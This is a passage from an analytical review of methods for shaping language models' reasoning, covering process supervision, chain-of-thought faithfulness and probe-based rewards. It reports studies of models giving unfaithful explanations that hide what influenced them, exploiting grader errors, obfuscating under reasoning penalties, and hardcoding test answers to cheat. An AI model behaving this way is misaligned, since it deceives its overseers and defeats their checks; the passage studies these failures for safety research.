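The mean term moves the centre of each cloud to its ideal place. If $\hat\mu_v$ is the centre of the cloud for the number $v$, $\mu_v$ is its target and there are $n$ numbers, then

$$L_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_v \frac{\lVert \hat\mu_v - \mu_v \rVert^2}{r_0^2}$$

where $r_0$ is the typical distance of the original centres from the middle. The targets lie on a circle with 1.45 times this radius, turned to match the original codes as closely as possible.

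The spread term controls how wide the clouds are:

$$L_{\text{spread}} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_0} - \tau\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the typical distance of a point from the centre of its cloud, and $\sigma_0$ is that distance in the original model. With $\tau$ at 1.25, the clouds should become 25% wider, but they still end up better separated because the circle grows by 45%.

The spread term matters most in a variant that pulls every point towards its target. Without the term, the clouds collapsed and accuracy fell from about 69% to 45%, likely because the differences within a cloud carry other information that the model needs. In the main version, which moves only the centres, removing the term lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

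Nothing in the loss refers to the correct month. For comparison, Todd and colleagues fine-tuned another model on the answers in the usual way. The training questions for both models had sums up to 24.

| Sum | Original model | Trained on answers | Trained on circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–24 | 79.0% | 100% | 96.8% |
| 25–48 | 22.9% | 78.0% | 66.9% |
| 49–96 | 27.4% | 58.6% | 67.9% |
| All | 36.3% | 71.9% | 73.3% |

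Training on circles did about as well overall as the other method, and better on the largest sums. The totals overstate how well both methods did, because they come from the best of many settings, such as which layer to train. When the researchers instead chose the settings by accuracy on sums from 25 to 36, both methods scored 62.8%. The correct answers therefore played some part in training on circles, since they guided the choice of settings, though not the weight updates.

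The position of the targets clearly mattered. Accuracy fell to 28.4% when the ideal circles were in randomly chosen directions, and to 10.2% when they were in the right directions but with the numbers shuffled. Enlarging the model's own uneven circles in the same probe directions, without correcting their shape, gave 61.9%. Placing the numbers evenly along a straight line gave 60.5%. Much of the gain therefore came from making the right two numbers more distinct, and the ideal circles added about 11 points more. Surprisingly, codes with a period of 2, which record only whether a number is odd or even, gave 63.0%.

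### Counting characters

The second task was to continue text with a fixed line width, which requires the model to track the number of characters since the last line break. Llama's breaks missed the right place by 13.5 characters on average. At layer 5, its codes for the count lie roughly on a helix, circling as the count rises while moving steadily in a third direction. Training the codes to fit an ideal helix reduced the error to 7.3 characters, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 4.6.

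A better fit to the helix didn't mean better performance. An ideal helix accounted for 69% of the variation in the original codes, 73% after ordinary fine-tuning and 93% after training on the helix. The model trained on the helix made larger errors, even though its codes fit the helix much better.

Other controls also suggest that the helix mattered less than the circles did. Training a probe's output to equal the character count, with no helix, gave an error of 7.9 characters. Even a helix in random directions reduced the error to 10.6, so part of the improvement had little to do with where the codes were. Training on the helix also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 65.4% to 62.5%, whereas training on the circles had left general performance unchanged.

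### Better circles, same answers

Todd and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the tidier circles caused the improvement in month answers. For each question, they copied the trained model's position on every circle into the original model and left everything else unchanged. Accuracy rose from 36.3% to 37.3%, about as much as from patching random directions. Patching in circles from the model trained on answers did no better. The helix gave a similar result, with the error falling only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters.

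The extra weights at layer 4 must therefore have changed something else. To find it, the researchers compared the two models' activations at layer 18 and picked the 16 directions in which they differed most. Patching those directions into the original model raised its accuracy to 68.9%, close to the trained model's 73.3%.

They then replaced the patched activations with averages to see what information they carried. Averages over all questions with the same sum still gave 60.5%. Averages over questions with the same number of months to add gave 22.2%, and averages over those with the same starting month gave 20.7%, both worse than no patch. So the directions mainly carry the sum. Training had targeted the codes for the two numbers being added, and the model developed a cleaner code for their total, largely outside the directions the loss covered.

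The timing could explain this. Earlier work located the addition at layer 18, so tidy codes for the two numbers may arrive there too late to help. To produce them at layer 18, training had to change layer 4, and the layers in between could then have computed the sum more accurately from better inputs. On this account, the circles at layer 18 are a sign of the improvement rather than its cause.

For line breaks, the loss may have targeted the wrong directions. When Todd and colleagues deleted the three directions in which the average activations for different counts vary most, the error at a width of 150 characters rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, so the original model clearly uses those directions. Deleting the three probe directions that define the trained helix had little effect at widths up to 150. But training an ideal helix in the directions the model does use barely helped, with an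 error of 13.2 characters, so knowing which directions matter was apparently not enough to determine what the activations there should be.

### Did the designers specify the computation?

Todd and colleagues see the results as support for the earlier accounts of how the model adds and counts. That seems right for the months, where random directions and shuffled numbers made the model worse. But the patching result rules out the stronger claim that the model now gets its answers from the internal state they specified. The answers improved mostly because of something else. Without the patching test, the sharper circles would have seemed to cause the better answers.

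The side effect was useful here because the task needs a better code for the sum, but nothing in the loss ensured that it would be. A designer who used the same method to make a model reason in an approved way could see the approved structure appear and the answers improve, and still not know what was producing the answers.

A swap loss constrains the computation more than a geometric loss does, because it scores how the answer changes when the state changes. The circle loss is closer to a label on a hidden layer, since it specifies the form of a state but not how the rest of the network uses it. It worked as well as it did because Llama could already add and already had the circles, and the targets were those same circles with the errors removed. Ideal circles in random directions, where the model had no such codes, lowered its accuracy. The experiment shows that designers can improve a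 computation they have found in a model, but not that they can install one the model lacks.

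## Does grading written steps shape the reasoning behind the answer?

Designers can often judge whether a language model's written step makes sense, even without a program for its hidden states to follow. Process supervision relies on these judgements, which come from people or from a model trained to imitate them.

### The safety case

Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research organisation Ought, made the safety case for grading steps in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). Any measure of outcomes is a stand-in for what people want, and it can't fully separate results that are good from results that look good. A capable system trained to score well may eventually do so in ways its designers would hate, such as tampering with the sensors that measure the result. Rewarding steps that people can judge reduces the incentive to find an opaque route to a high score. Process supervision also works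 where nobody can wait for the outcome, as with forecasts several decades ahead.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) make the argument more precise in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Suppose an assistant is trained on its users' total satisfaction over many conversations. It can raise that total by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action on its own, and later ratings don't count towards earlier actions, the assistant gets no reward for the later satisfaction a nudge produces. It could still influence people, but training wouldn't favour it for doing so. According to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, this idea is now also called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

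That argument is about which actions earn a reward, so it holds whether or not a model's written steps describe how it thinks. Anyone who hopes that grading steps will also make the model think as intended must further assume that the written steps are the computation that produces the answer.

In the systems Stuhlmüller and Byun had in mind, the design does much to guarantee that the intermediate steps reflect the reasoning behind the answer. For example, separately trained networks turn a question into search terms, pick out relevant passages, and summarise them. A single language model that writes a chain of steps has no such divisions. It has access to the question throughout and may compute an answer before it writes anything. Uesato and colleagues warn that most of the reasoning happens in the activations, so the written steps need not represent it.

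Stuhlmüller and Byun expect that training all the components of a system together on the final result will nearly always improve that result, but that the components will soon lose their individual meanings. They suggest that a process-based system could itself reject changes of this kind. When Ought posted their essay on a forum, a reader objected that the people running the system would be under strong pressure to train on the outcome and had no clear reason to build in a rule against it.

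### Similar answers, different reasoning

Uesato and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision, using a 70-billion-parameter language model and the school-level problems in GSM8K. One version saw five worked examples, then trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer. Another learned to imitate full solutions written by people, which gives every step a target but does not grade the model's steps. Each model wrote 96 solutions per test problem. The researchers took the most common answer or used a trained grader to choose one, then had people check the steps behind 200 correct answers from each model.

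| Training | How the solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answers only | Grader trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Grader trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Grader trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then rewards from the answer-trained grader | Same grader | 12.7% | 3.4% |
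| Imitation, then rewards from the step-trained grader | Same grader | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two models got about the same number of answers right, but the one trained on answers had faulty steps far more often. In one solution, it correctly calculated that someone uses 12 face masks in two days, but included the statement "there are 2 days in a day". The exact rates are uncertain because the raters often disagreed. Counting only the mistakes that both raters found would lower the 19.8% to 7.9%, while counting those that either rater found would raise it to 31.7%.

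Rewards based on step grades made no clear difference (last two rows). The grader trained only on answers had apparently learned to check steps anyway. Its verdicts matched people's step labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a grader than working out the answer. They expect this result to carry over poorly to other fields, because a wrong step in mathematics usually makes the answer wrong, while manipulating a user may improve the user's rating.

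### A grader trained on 800,000 steps

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition problems, and a grader based on GPT-4 learned to predict their marks. Its score for a whole solution is the probability that every step is correct:

$$\text{score} = \prod_i P(\text{step } i \text{ is correct})$$

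When the step-trained grader chose among many solutions to each of 500 test problems, the chosen answer was right 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, its choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained on answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

These two graders had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a fairer test in which their large grader labelled the same solutions for several smaller graders to train on. Step labels still gave better results at every amount of data, probably because they show where a mistake is, while a wrong answer shows only that the solution contains one.

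Lightman and colleagues call this a "negative alignment tax", meaning the safer method also performs better. But they never trained the solver on the step grades. The same model wrote the solutions whichever grader chose among them, so the experiment shows that step labels make better graders but doesn't show whether they change how a solver reasons.

### Step rewards in 2026

Collecting human labels on this scale is expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains its grader on labels derived from Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A more common method samples many continuations from a step and marks the step as good if they tend to reach the right answer. But a step can lead to a right answer without being correct, as Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) note in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*.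 Labels from this method also weaken the safety case, since they reward a step for its results.

Step rewards can improve a model's answers while making its reasoning worse. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Their step reward was the share of written steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for very long chains.

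| Reward | Right answers | Reasoning valid as a whole | Steps matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% | 77% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 64% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% | 84% |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | – | – |

The abstract reports better reasoning from the steps-only reward, but these measurements show the opposite. The steps-only model wrote long chains that often contradicted themselves, perhaps because a correct calculation could earn credit even if it didn't fit with the rest of the chain. The evidence is limited because Palandye and colleagues ran each setting once and checked the reasoning on 45 questions, so 22% and 40% are 10 and 18 solutions.

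When the rewards come from a learned grader, a model can also learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the product of its step scores. The scores rose quickly, but correctness barely changed. The model got 31.2% of GSM8K problems right, compared with 71.1% when trained on answers alone.

Their alternative leaves an automatic answer checker in charge. For each problem, the model writes several solutions, and training favours those that do better than the group's average. If they are all wrong, the answers provide nothing to learn from, which was the case for 46% of the training problems before training began. Only then does VeriGate use the step scores. It gives each step the sum of its own score and all later ones, and compares this with the average for the problem:

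$$A_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}-\bar c}{\sigma}, \qquad c_{ij} = \sum_{k \ge j} r_{ik}$$

Here $r_{ik}$ is the grader's score for step $k$ of solution $i$, and $\sigma$ is the spread of the sums. A trick that raises every sum $c_{ij}$ by the same amount gives no advantage. But a trick that adds a fixed amount to every step's score still can, because it raises the sums more in longer solutions.

VeriGate raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 24.8% to 27.8% for the small model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for one with 7 billion parameters, compared with training on answers alone. The paper's headline gains of 20% and 12% are relative. Agrawal and colleagues also scored the models with a separate grader not used in training. The model trained directly on step scores averaged 0.51 with the training grader and 0.03 with the separate one, while VeriGate averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both models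 answered correctly less than 2% of the time in this test, so VeriGate's higher step scores from the separate grader had not yet led to more solved problems.

### When outcomes teach step checking

Fan, Cong and colleagues trained a grader without step labels. The grader reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, marks each step as right or wrong, and then predicts whether the answer is correct. The reward depends only on that last prediction. Training on 3,200 solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score for finding the first wrong step from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100.

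They also derive a condition for when this should work. Let $Z$ be the grader's written thoughts, $Y$ the true validity of each step, $D$ whether the answer is correct, and $R$ what the grader represents before it writes anything. Then

$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the information the thoughts contain about the steps, beyond what was already in $R$. The right side contains the initial uncertainty about the outcome, the uncertainty corresponding to the grader's error rate $P_e$, and any uncertainty that would remain even if someone knew which steps were valid.

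Suppose half the solutions are correct, the grader has no information about which ones until it writes, and its final verdict is wrong 10% of the time. Then the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0.47 bits. In mathematics, the steps nearly determine the outcome, so the last term is close to zero and the thoughts must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. If the steps instead left 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the lower bound would fall to 0.03 bits.

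The experiments fit this account. The same training improved the detection of first errors by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points on tasks where a model uses tools over many turns. Failure on these tasks often comes from something the model didn't do, and no single step is clearly wrong. The training also failed for one weaker model in mathematics. That model got better at judging answers, but its step checking peaked early and then got worse. Fan, Cong and colleagues think the model learned a shortcut for predicting the outcome.

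The link between steps and outcome is weakest when a bad step helps produce a good-looking result, which is also when the safety case matters most. Outcome rewards then give a grader little reason to object to the step.

### Valid steps for an answer chosen beforehand

Even a perfect step grader can't tell where an answer came from. Suppose a manager asks a model to choose between two suppliers. Supplier A charges £900 and delivers in ten days, while supplier B charges £1,000 and delivers in four. The manager mentions that he likes B. The model settles on B because of that remark and then writes:

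1. B delivers six days sooner than A.
2. B costs £100 more, or about £17 for each day saved.
3. A shorter wait makes it less likely that the firm will run out of parts.
4. On balance, B is the better choice.

The first three steps are true and the fourth is a reasonable judgement. If a grader gives each step a probability of 0.97, the solution scores 0.97⁴, or about 0.89. If the manager had liked A, the model could have written equally sound steps about saving money and scored just as well.

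A model that really weighed cost against speed could write the same four lines about B and get the same score, because the grader sees only the question and the text. Step rewards on this question therefore can't favour that model over the one that followed the remark. This is less of a problem in arithmetic, where a wrong answer chosen beforehand usually forces a wrong step that a grader can catch.

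Models can easily write reasoning that justifies an answer reached some other way. To study such reasoning, *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) gave models the correct answer and asked for convincing steps leading to it. Models also write it without being asked. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which the correct option was always in the same position in the prompt's examples. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position in a new question, and their explanations never mentioned it. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases where the model made up plausible steps to support an answer it had been given.

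Models also sometimes make a mistake in a written step and still reach the right answer without writing a correction. A step grader would mark down such a solution even if the computation behind it was sound.

### Do models report what influenced them?

If changing the manager's remark makes the model pick A, the remark influenced its answer. Researchers test written reasoning in the same way. They add a hint to a question, keep the cases where the hint changes the model's answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Anthropic compares adding the hint to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam.

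*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test on twelve reasoning models and found higher rates, from 39.7% to 89.9%, with an overall rate of 69.7% across 10,276 cases.

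Some of that difference comes from how researchers score the responses. DeepSeek R1 reached 74.8% in the newer study, almost twice its earlier rate. *Lie to Me* also used a second scoring method, which raised the average across models to 82.6% and one model's score from 56.9% to 80.2%. The size of the problem is therefore uncertain, but even the best model left out about one influence in ten by the main measure.

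*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This seems right if "faithful" means that the written steps determine the answer. The manager's remark might lead the model to write about speed rather than cost, and those steps might then determine the answer, but they would still omit the reason the model chose them. Someone who grades steps to catch hidden influences needs the steps to be complete as well as to determine the answer.

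Training models to reason at length seems to make their written reasoning more faithful. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models were much more reliable than ordinary models at describing the cues that influenced them. They also found evidence that training with reward models makes responses less faithful, which would be a problem for step grading if it applies there too. Baker and colleagues (2025) warn in *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* that penalising unwanted content in written reasoning can remove the content without removing the behaviour.

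### Tasks that need the steps

Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks that a model can do without written reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) tests how much an answer depends on the written steps. Jia and Mu altered one step of a correct solution, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, the final answer became wrong in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on a test of general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. On GSM8K, then, a grader would mostly be checking steps that the model could get wrong and still answer correctly.

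The task mattered much more than the type of alteration. False statements in words made only 6.5% of the GSM8K answers wrong, while changed numbers made 64.5% of the answers wrong on harder arithmetic.

But these figures don't cleanly separate tasks that need steps from tasks the model finds difficult. Within the general knowledge test, errors in the written steps carried through to the answer in 53.7% of cases on "global facts" and 7.5% on high-school psychology. Recalling a fact doesn't require written steps, so the model was probably easier to mislead when it was unsure.

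An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret, because the model may have either not used the false step or corrected it. Jia and Mu used a second model to tell these cases apart. Depending on its instructions, the second model classified from 4% to 89% of the unchanged answers as produced without using the step.

For some tasks, theory gives clearer evidence that a model uses its written steps. If a standard conjecture holds, a transformer can't combine a long list of A5 rearrangements in one pass, so a model that gets them right must be using what it wrote. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. It also cites the view that written steps are best seen as stored intermediate state rather than as an explanation. On that view, a model could depend on its text without the words meaning what a reader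 takes them to mean.

Even when a model needs written steps for part of a task, other things can influence its answer. For example, it might need twenty lines to calculate what each supplier would cost over ten years, get every line right, and still pick the supplier the manager said they liked. The model doesn't need to write anything down to follow the manager's remark, so a grader could check every calculation without finding what decided the answer.

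## What happens when a reading of the network's internals becomes the reward?

The model that chose supplier B because the manager liked B wrote four sound reasoning steps, so nobody could tell from the text why it chose B. Its activations might reveal the reason. If a probe can detect that a model is following someone's wishes rather than weighing the options, designers can train against the probe's score. The effect on the model depends on how the score enters training and which network the probe reads.

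### In the loss or in the reward

The score can be an extra term in the loss. To make a small language model less toxic, Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained it on

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda \cdot p(h)$$

Here $L_{\text{text}}$ is the usual error in predicting the next token, $h$ is the model's activations at one layer, and $p(h)$ is the probability of toxic text that the probe reads from them. The probe's own weights stay fixed, and gradient descent works back through the probe to the weights of the model. If the probe turns a weighted sum $w \cdot h$ into a probability in the usual way, then

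$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial h} = p(1-p)\,w$$

so each update pushes the activations away from $w$, the direction the probe measures. The text may or may not change with them. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, accepts that naive training of this kind makes the probe less effective and leaves the behaviour in place.

The score can instead serve as a reward. Suppose a model is asked when the Eiffel Tower was finished, and it answers 1889 half the time and 1887 the other half. A probe for false claims gives the first answer a score of 0.1 and the second 0.8. If the reward is one minus the score, the rewards are 0.9 and 0.2, which average 0.55. Reinforcement learning makes 1889 more likely because its reward is above average, and 1887 less likely because its reward is below. Reinforcement learning doesn't calculate how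 either score would change if the activations were different.

Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model writes text $y$, and $R(y)$ the reward for it. The gradient of the average reward has two parts:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}[R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)] + \mathbb{E}[\nabla R(y)]$$

The first part changes how often the model writes each text. The second changes the score that the same text receives, but the policy gradient methods developers use for language models leave this second part out. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Obfuscation Atlas* that a probe penalty in the reward therefore acts on what the model writes. It puts no direct pressure on the activations behind a given text, although they can still shift indirectly because the same weights produce both.

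Designers also choose whether the probe reads activations from the model in training or from a frozen copy of the original model that processes the same text. With a frozen copy, $R$ depends only on the text, so the second part of the gradient is exactly zero. The answer 1887 still scores 0.8 no matter how the trained model comes to represent it, and the model can raise its reward only by writing something else.

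The drawback of this protection is that a frozen copy with a probe attached can't reward the trained model for a change in its internal computation unless the text changes too. The copy and probe are a fixed function from text to a number, like any other automatic grader. They may make a very good grader, because they draw on everything the original model represents, but they will give the same score to two models that produce the same four lines about supplier B through different internal computations, just as the step grader did.

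### Rewarding corrections of false claims

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used a frozen copy of Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT to train the model to hallucinate less, that is, to make fewer false claims. They worked with about 20,000 questions on subjects such as biology, law and history, and Gemma's long answers contained about 64 checkable claims each. A stronger model with web search can check these claims, but reinforcement learning would need it to do so repeatedly, which is expensive. So Prasad and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro check a set of answers in advance and trained probes on Gemma's activations to reproduce Gemini's verdicts.

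The training loop uses four probes:

1. Gemma writes an answer, and a localisation probe marks where each claim begins and ends.
2. A classification probe estimates the probability that each claim is false.
3. For each claim that this probe flags, a separate prompt asks Gemma to keep, retract or correct it, and to write a suitable reply.
4. The frozen copy processes the reply, and a probe on its activations estimates the probability that the reply deals with the error. Retractions and corrections have separate probes, since a retraction only has to identify the doubtful claim and admit the doubt, while a correction also has to supply a true one.
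5. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely.

The full reward multiplies the probe's score by two others, for whether the reply is legible and whether it is on topic:

$$R = p_{\text{probe}} \times \text{legibility} \times \text{relevance}$$

The original Gemma judges the last two from the text. Because the scores multiply, a reply that gets 0.9 from the probe and 0.1 for legibility earns at most 0.09. Retracting is easier to learn than correcting, so Prasad and colleagues added a constraint that kept the mix near 60% corrections and 40% retractions. Training took 360 updates.

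The probes keep running when people use the model. For each flagged claim, Gemma generates 32 replies. A majority vote decides between retracting and correcting the claim, and the system inserts the highest-scoring reply of that kind into the answer before Gemma continues.

### Where the 58% comes from

This complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original Gemma. The table shows how much each source contributed to that reduction, as a percentage of the original rate.

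| Source of the reduction | Points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims on its own | 10 |
| The model makes fewer false claims after seeing corrections earlier in its answer | 35 |
| The corrections and retractions deal with individual claims | 13 |

Most of the improvement therefore comes from intervention at run time. Without the probes, the trained model hallucinated only 10% less than the original. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a web page summarising the paper, reports that the untrained model with inserted corrections already achieved 24.9 of the 35 points in the middle row. The untrained model's overall reduction was similar to the 31% that the trained model reached when the system saved the corrections separately instead of inserting them.

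Goodfire offers two explanations for the effect of inserted corrections. Later claims can't build on an error that the model has already withdrawn, and seeing its own corrections may make the model generally more careful. With corrections inserted, it does make slightly fewer claims, 59.1 per answer instead of 63.6. The trained model without insertions made 63.4, so its 10% improvement didn't come from making fewer claims.

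In answers with inserted corrections, 85% of the claims the probes flagged were false, but the probes caught only 56% of the false claims. Gemini judged that the system had corrected 22% of the false claims caught, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%.

Even so, the probes gave information that Gemma's own ratings didn't. For each flagged claim, Prasad and colleagues drew 256 replies from the original model and picked the best using either the probes or Gemma's ratings from 1 to 10. The replies picked using the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. The probes can decode useful information that the model doesn't use, and using their readings as the reward turns that information into better text.

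After training, the reward probes worked equally well on the trained model's activations and on the frozen copy's, though Prasad and colleagues tested this in a single run. Goodfire concludes that changing behaviour is far easier than changing representations. The experiment can't support that comparison, because the use of a frozen copy meant that changing the trained model's representations couldn't increase the reward. It does show that a probe can remain usable after this much reinforcement learning.

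Gemini also supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation, so any blind spots it has would affect both. Prasad and colleagues checked labels by hand to guard against this. In rare cases, repeated or severe insertions made the rest of an answer incoherent. Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, except on MMLU, which fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Prasad and colleagues estimate that the first 300 updates would have cost about $344,000 with Gemini as the grader, compared with $3,818 for the probes.

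Everyone who wrote the paper works at Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the results. The company announced a $150 million funding round in 2026, according to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*. It sells Silico, which its page *Build AI models the way you write software* calls the first platform for intentional model design. Another of its customer pages, *Large Language Models*, lists the 58% reduction as a key finding, but a customer who used the trained model without the probes could expect the 10% reduction.

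### Cancelling side lessons in preference data

Prasad and colleagues knew which behaviour they wanted to change, but developers often don't know what a model will learn from their data. Preference data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. If the better answers also happen to contain more emoji, a model may learn to use emoji. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, another Goodfire study, published in June, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used interpretability tools to find such unintended lessons and then cancel them.

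Their starting point is a standard result about training that maximises a reward $r$ while penalising departures from the original model $\pi_0$. The best solution is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.5, an answer whose reward is higher by 1 becomes 7.4 times more likely relative to its rival. Now suppose a tool gives each answer a score $s(y)$ for emoji. Designers can subtract it from the reward:

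$$r'(y) = r(y) - \lambda\, s(y)$$

If the favoured answer scores 0.6 higher for emoji and λ is 0.5, the gap in reward shrinks from 1 to 0.7, and the factor from 7.4 to 4.1. Reversing the sign of the correction strengthens a concept instead. Bhalla and colleagues call this reward shaping and compare it with three other uses of the same kind of information:

- Filtering removes the examples or tokens in which the concept explains the preference.
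- Activation steering adds the concept's direction to the activations during training, so that the weights don't have to learn to produce it.
- Inoculation prompting asks for the concept in the prompt during training and drops the request afterwards.

Besides probes, they used steering vectors and sparse autoencoders to measure the concept. A steering vector is the average difference between activations with and without the concept. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

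The autoencoders also helped predict what a model would learn from a dataset. Bhalla and colleagues compared the features of preferred and rejected answers in Dolci, an open preference dataset, and then trained Llama-3.1-8B on it. Their predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how features changed across the whole dataset, and 58% for changes tied to particular kinds of prompt. For instance, they correctly predicted that training on Dolci would make the model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

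To undo that damage, Bhalla and colleagues tried the methods on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Only reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Filtering can only remove a lesson from the data, whereas reward shaping with a larger λ can push the model beyond what the data contains. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement here, although it had worked when they planted artificial traits in the data. Steering towards refusal in the preferred answers did poorly and weakened the refusal direction's effect on the model, even when they recomputed the direction. Steering on the rejected answers worked better and kept the direction usable.

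In one experiment, Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce one formatting habit at a time: bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal rules or dashes. A text search can count these, so the results don't depend on a model's judgement. Token filtering and reward shaping worked best overall, but a penalty on one habit usually reduced the others too. The linear probes apparently measured formatting in general. Features from sparse autoencoders were more specific, but penalizing them reduced the target habit less, perhaps because an autoencoder splits a concept such as bold text into several features and the penalty covered only some of them.

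Four behaviours that appeared only with certain prompts were even harder to reduce: flattery in answers about physics, questionable fan fiction, recognition of benchmark questions, and invented links on sensitive topics. Even the best method produced a statistically reliable reduction only for the links. Raising the penalty on general sycophancy returned sycophancy roughly to its level before preference training, but raising it further only lowered accuracy on other tasks. Making the model more playful was easy, but accuracy fell roughly in proportion to λ. A penalty acts on whatever the tool measures, and there may be no single score that isolates a behaviour closely tied to many others.

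### Does the probe still work afterwards?

Wehner and Fritz measured how each way of using a probe affects the probe itself. They asked Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, to respond to toxic comments from the internet. They trained probes on the average activations at layer 20 to predict the output of a separate classifier that detects toxicity from the text.

In the first experiment, the original model wrote five responses to each comment, and a probe scored them for toxicity. The model then trained on pairs, with the least toxic response as the preferred answer and the most toxic as the rejected one. Scoring finished before training began, so no gradient passed through the probe, and it read only the original model. A comparison run used the text classifier's scores to select the pairs. In the second experiment, the model trained on the toxic comments themselves, with the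 probe's score as a penalty in the loss. A model could encounter similar text when training on an unfiltered scrape of social media.

The last two columns show how well probes detected toxicity after training, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training never used the held-out probes. Wehner and Fritz fitted the retrained probes to the new activations.

| Training | Toxic responses | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
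|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs chosen by text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Pairs chosen by one probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Pairs chosen by ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic text, no penalty | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic text, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Toxic text, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The original model gave toxic responses 22% to 23% of the time. Choosing pairs with a probe reduced this almost as much as choosing them with the text classifier, and it left toxicity easier to detect. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model to tell the two answers apart favors keeping the features that separate them. With the penalty in the loss, the score of the single probe that supplied it fell from 0.974 to 0.942, but a retrained probe scored 0.973. The information was still in the activations, in a slightly different direction,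 so a designer who can retrain a probe may not need to keep a large set of probes in reserve.

Each method was run only once, and Wehner and Fritz describe the results as noisy. They measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the gap between 11% and 14% is three responses. The classifier that counted toxic responses had also chosen the pairs in the first row, which favours that row. That row's probe scores are also odd, because a probe fitted to the new activations should do at least as well as an old one, but it did worse. With the penalty in the loss, toxicity ranged from 32% to 42% when they varied the penalty's strength a thousandfold and tried different ways of combining ten probes, so the drop from 38% to 35% may be chance.

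Wehner and Fritz add that they can't tell whether training on probe-chosen pairs made the model's internal processing less toxic or only its responses. A high probe score shows that the activations still separate toxic from harmless responses, but this would be true both of a model that represents toxicity to avoid it and of one that merely suppresses toxic responses.

### When a penalty on deception produced honest models

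Anyone can see a toxic response, so a probe adds little there. Deception is a better reason to look inside. Taufeeque and colleagues built a coding task in which models come to cheat without encouragement, by writing the answers to the tests directly into their programs. They then trained models with a reward that included a penalty from a deception probe. In outline, it was

$$R = \text{tests passed} - \alpha \cdot \text{probe score} - \beta \cdot \text{distance from the original model}$$

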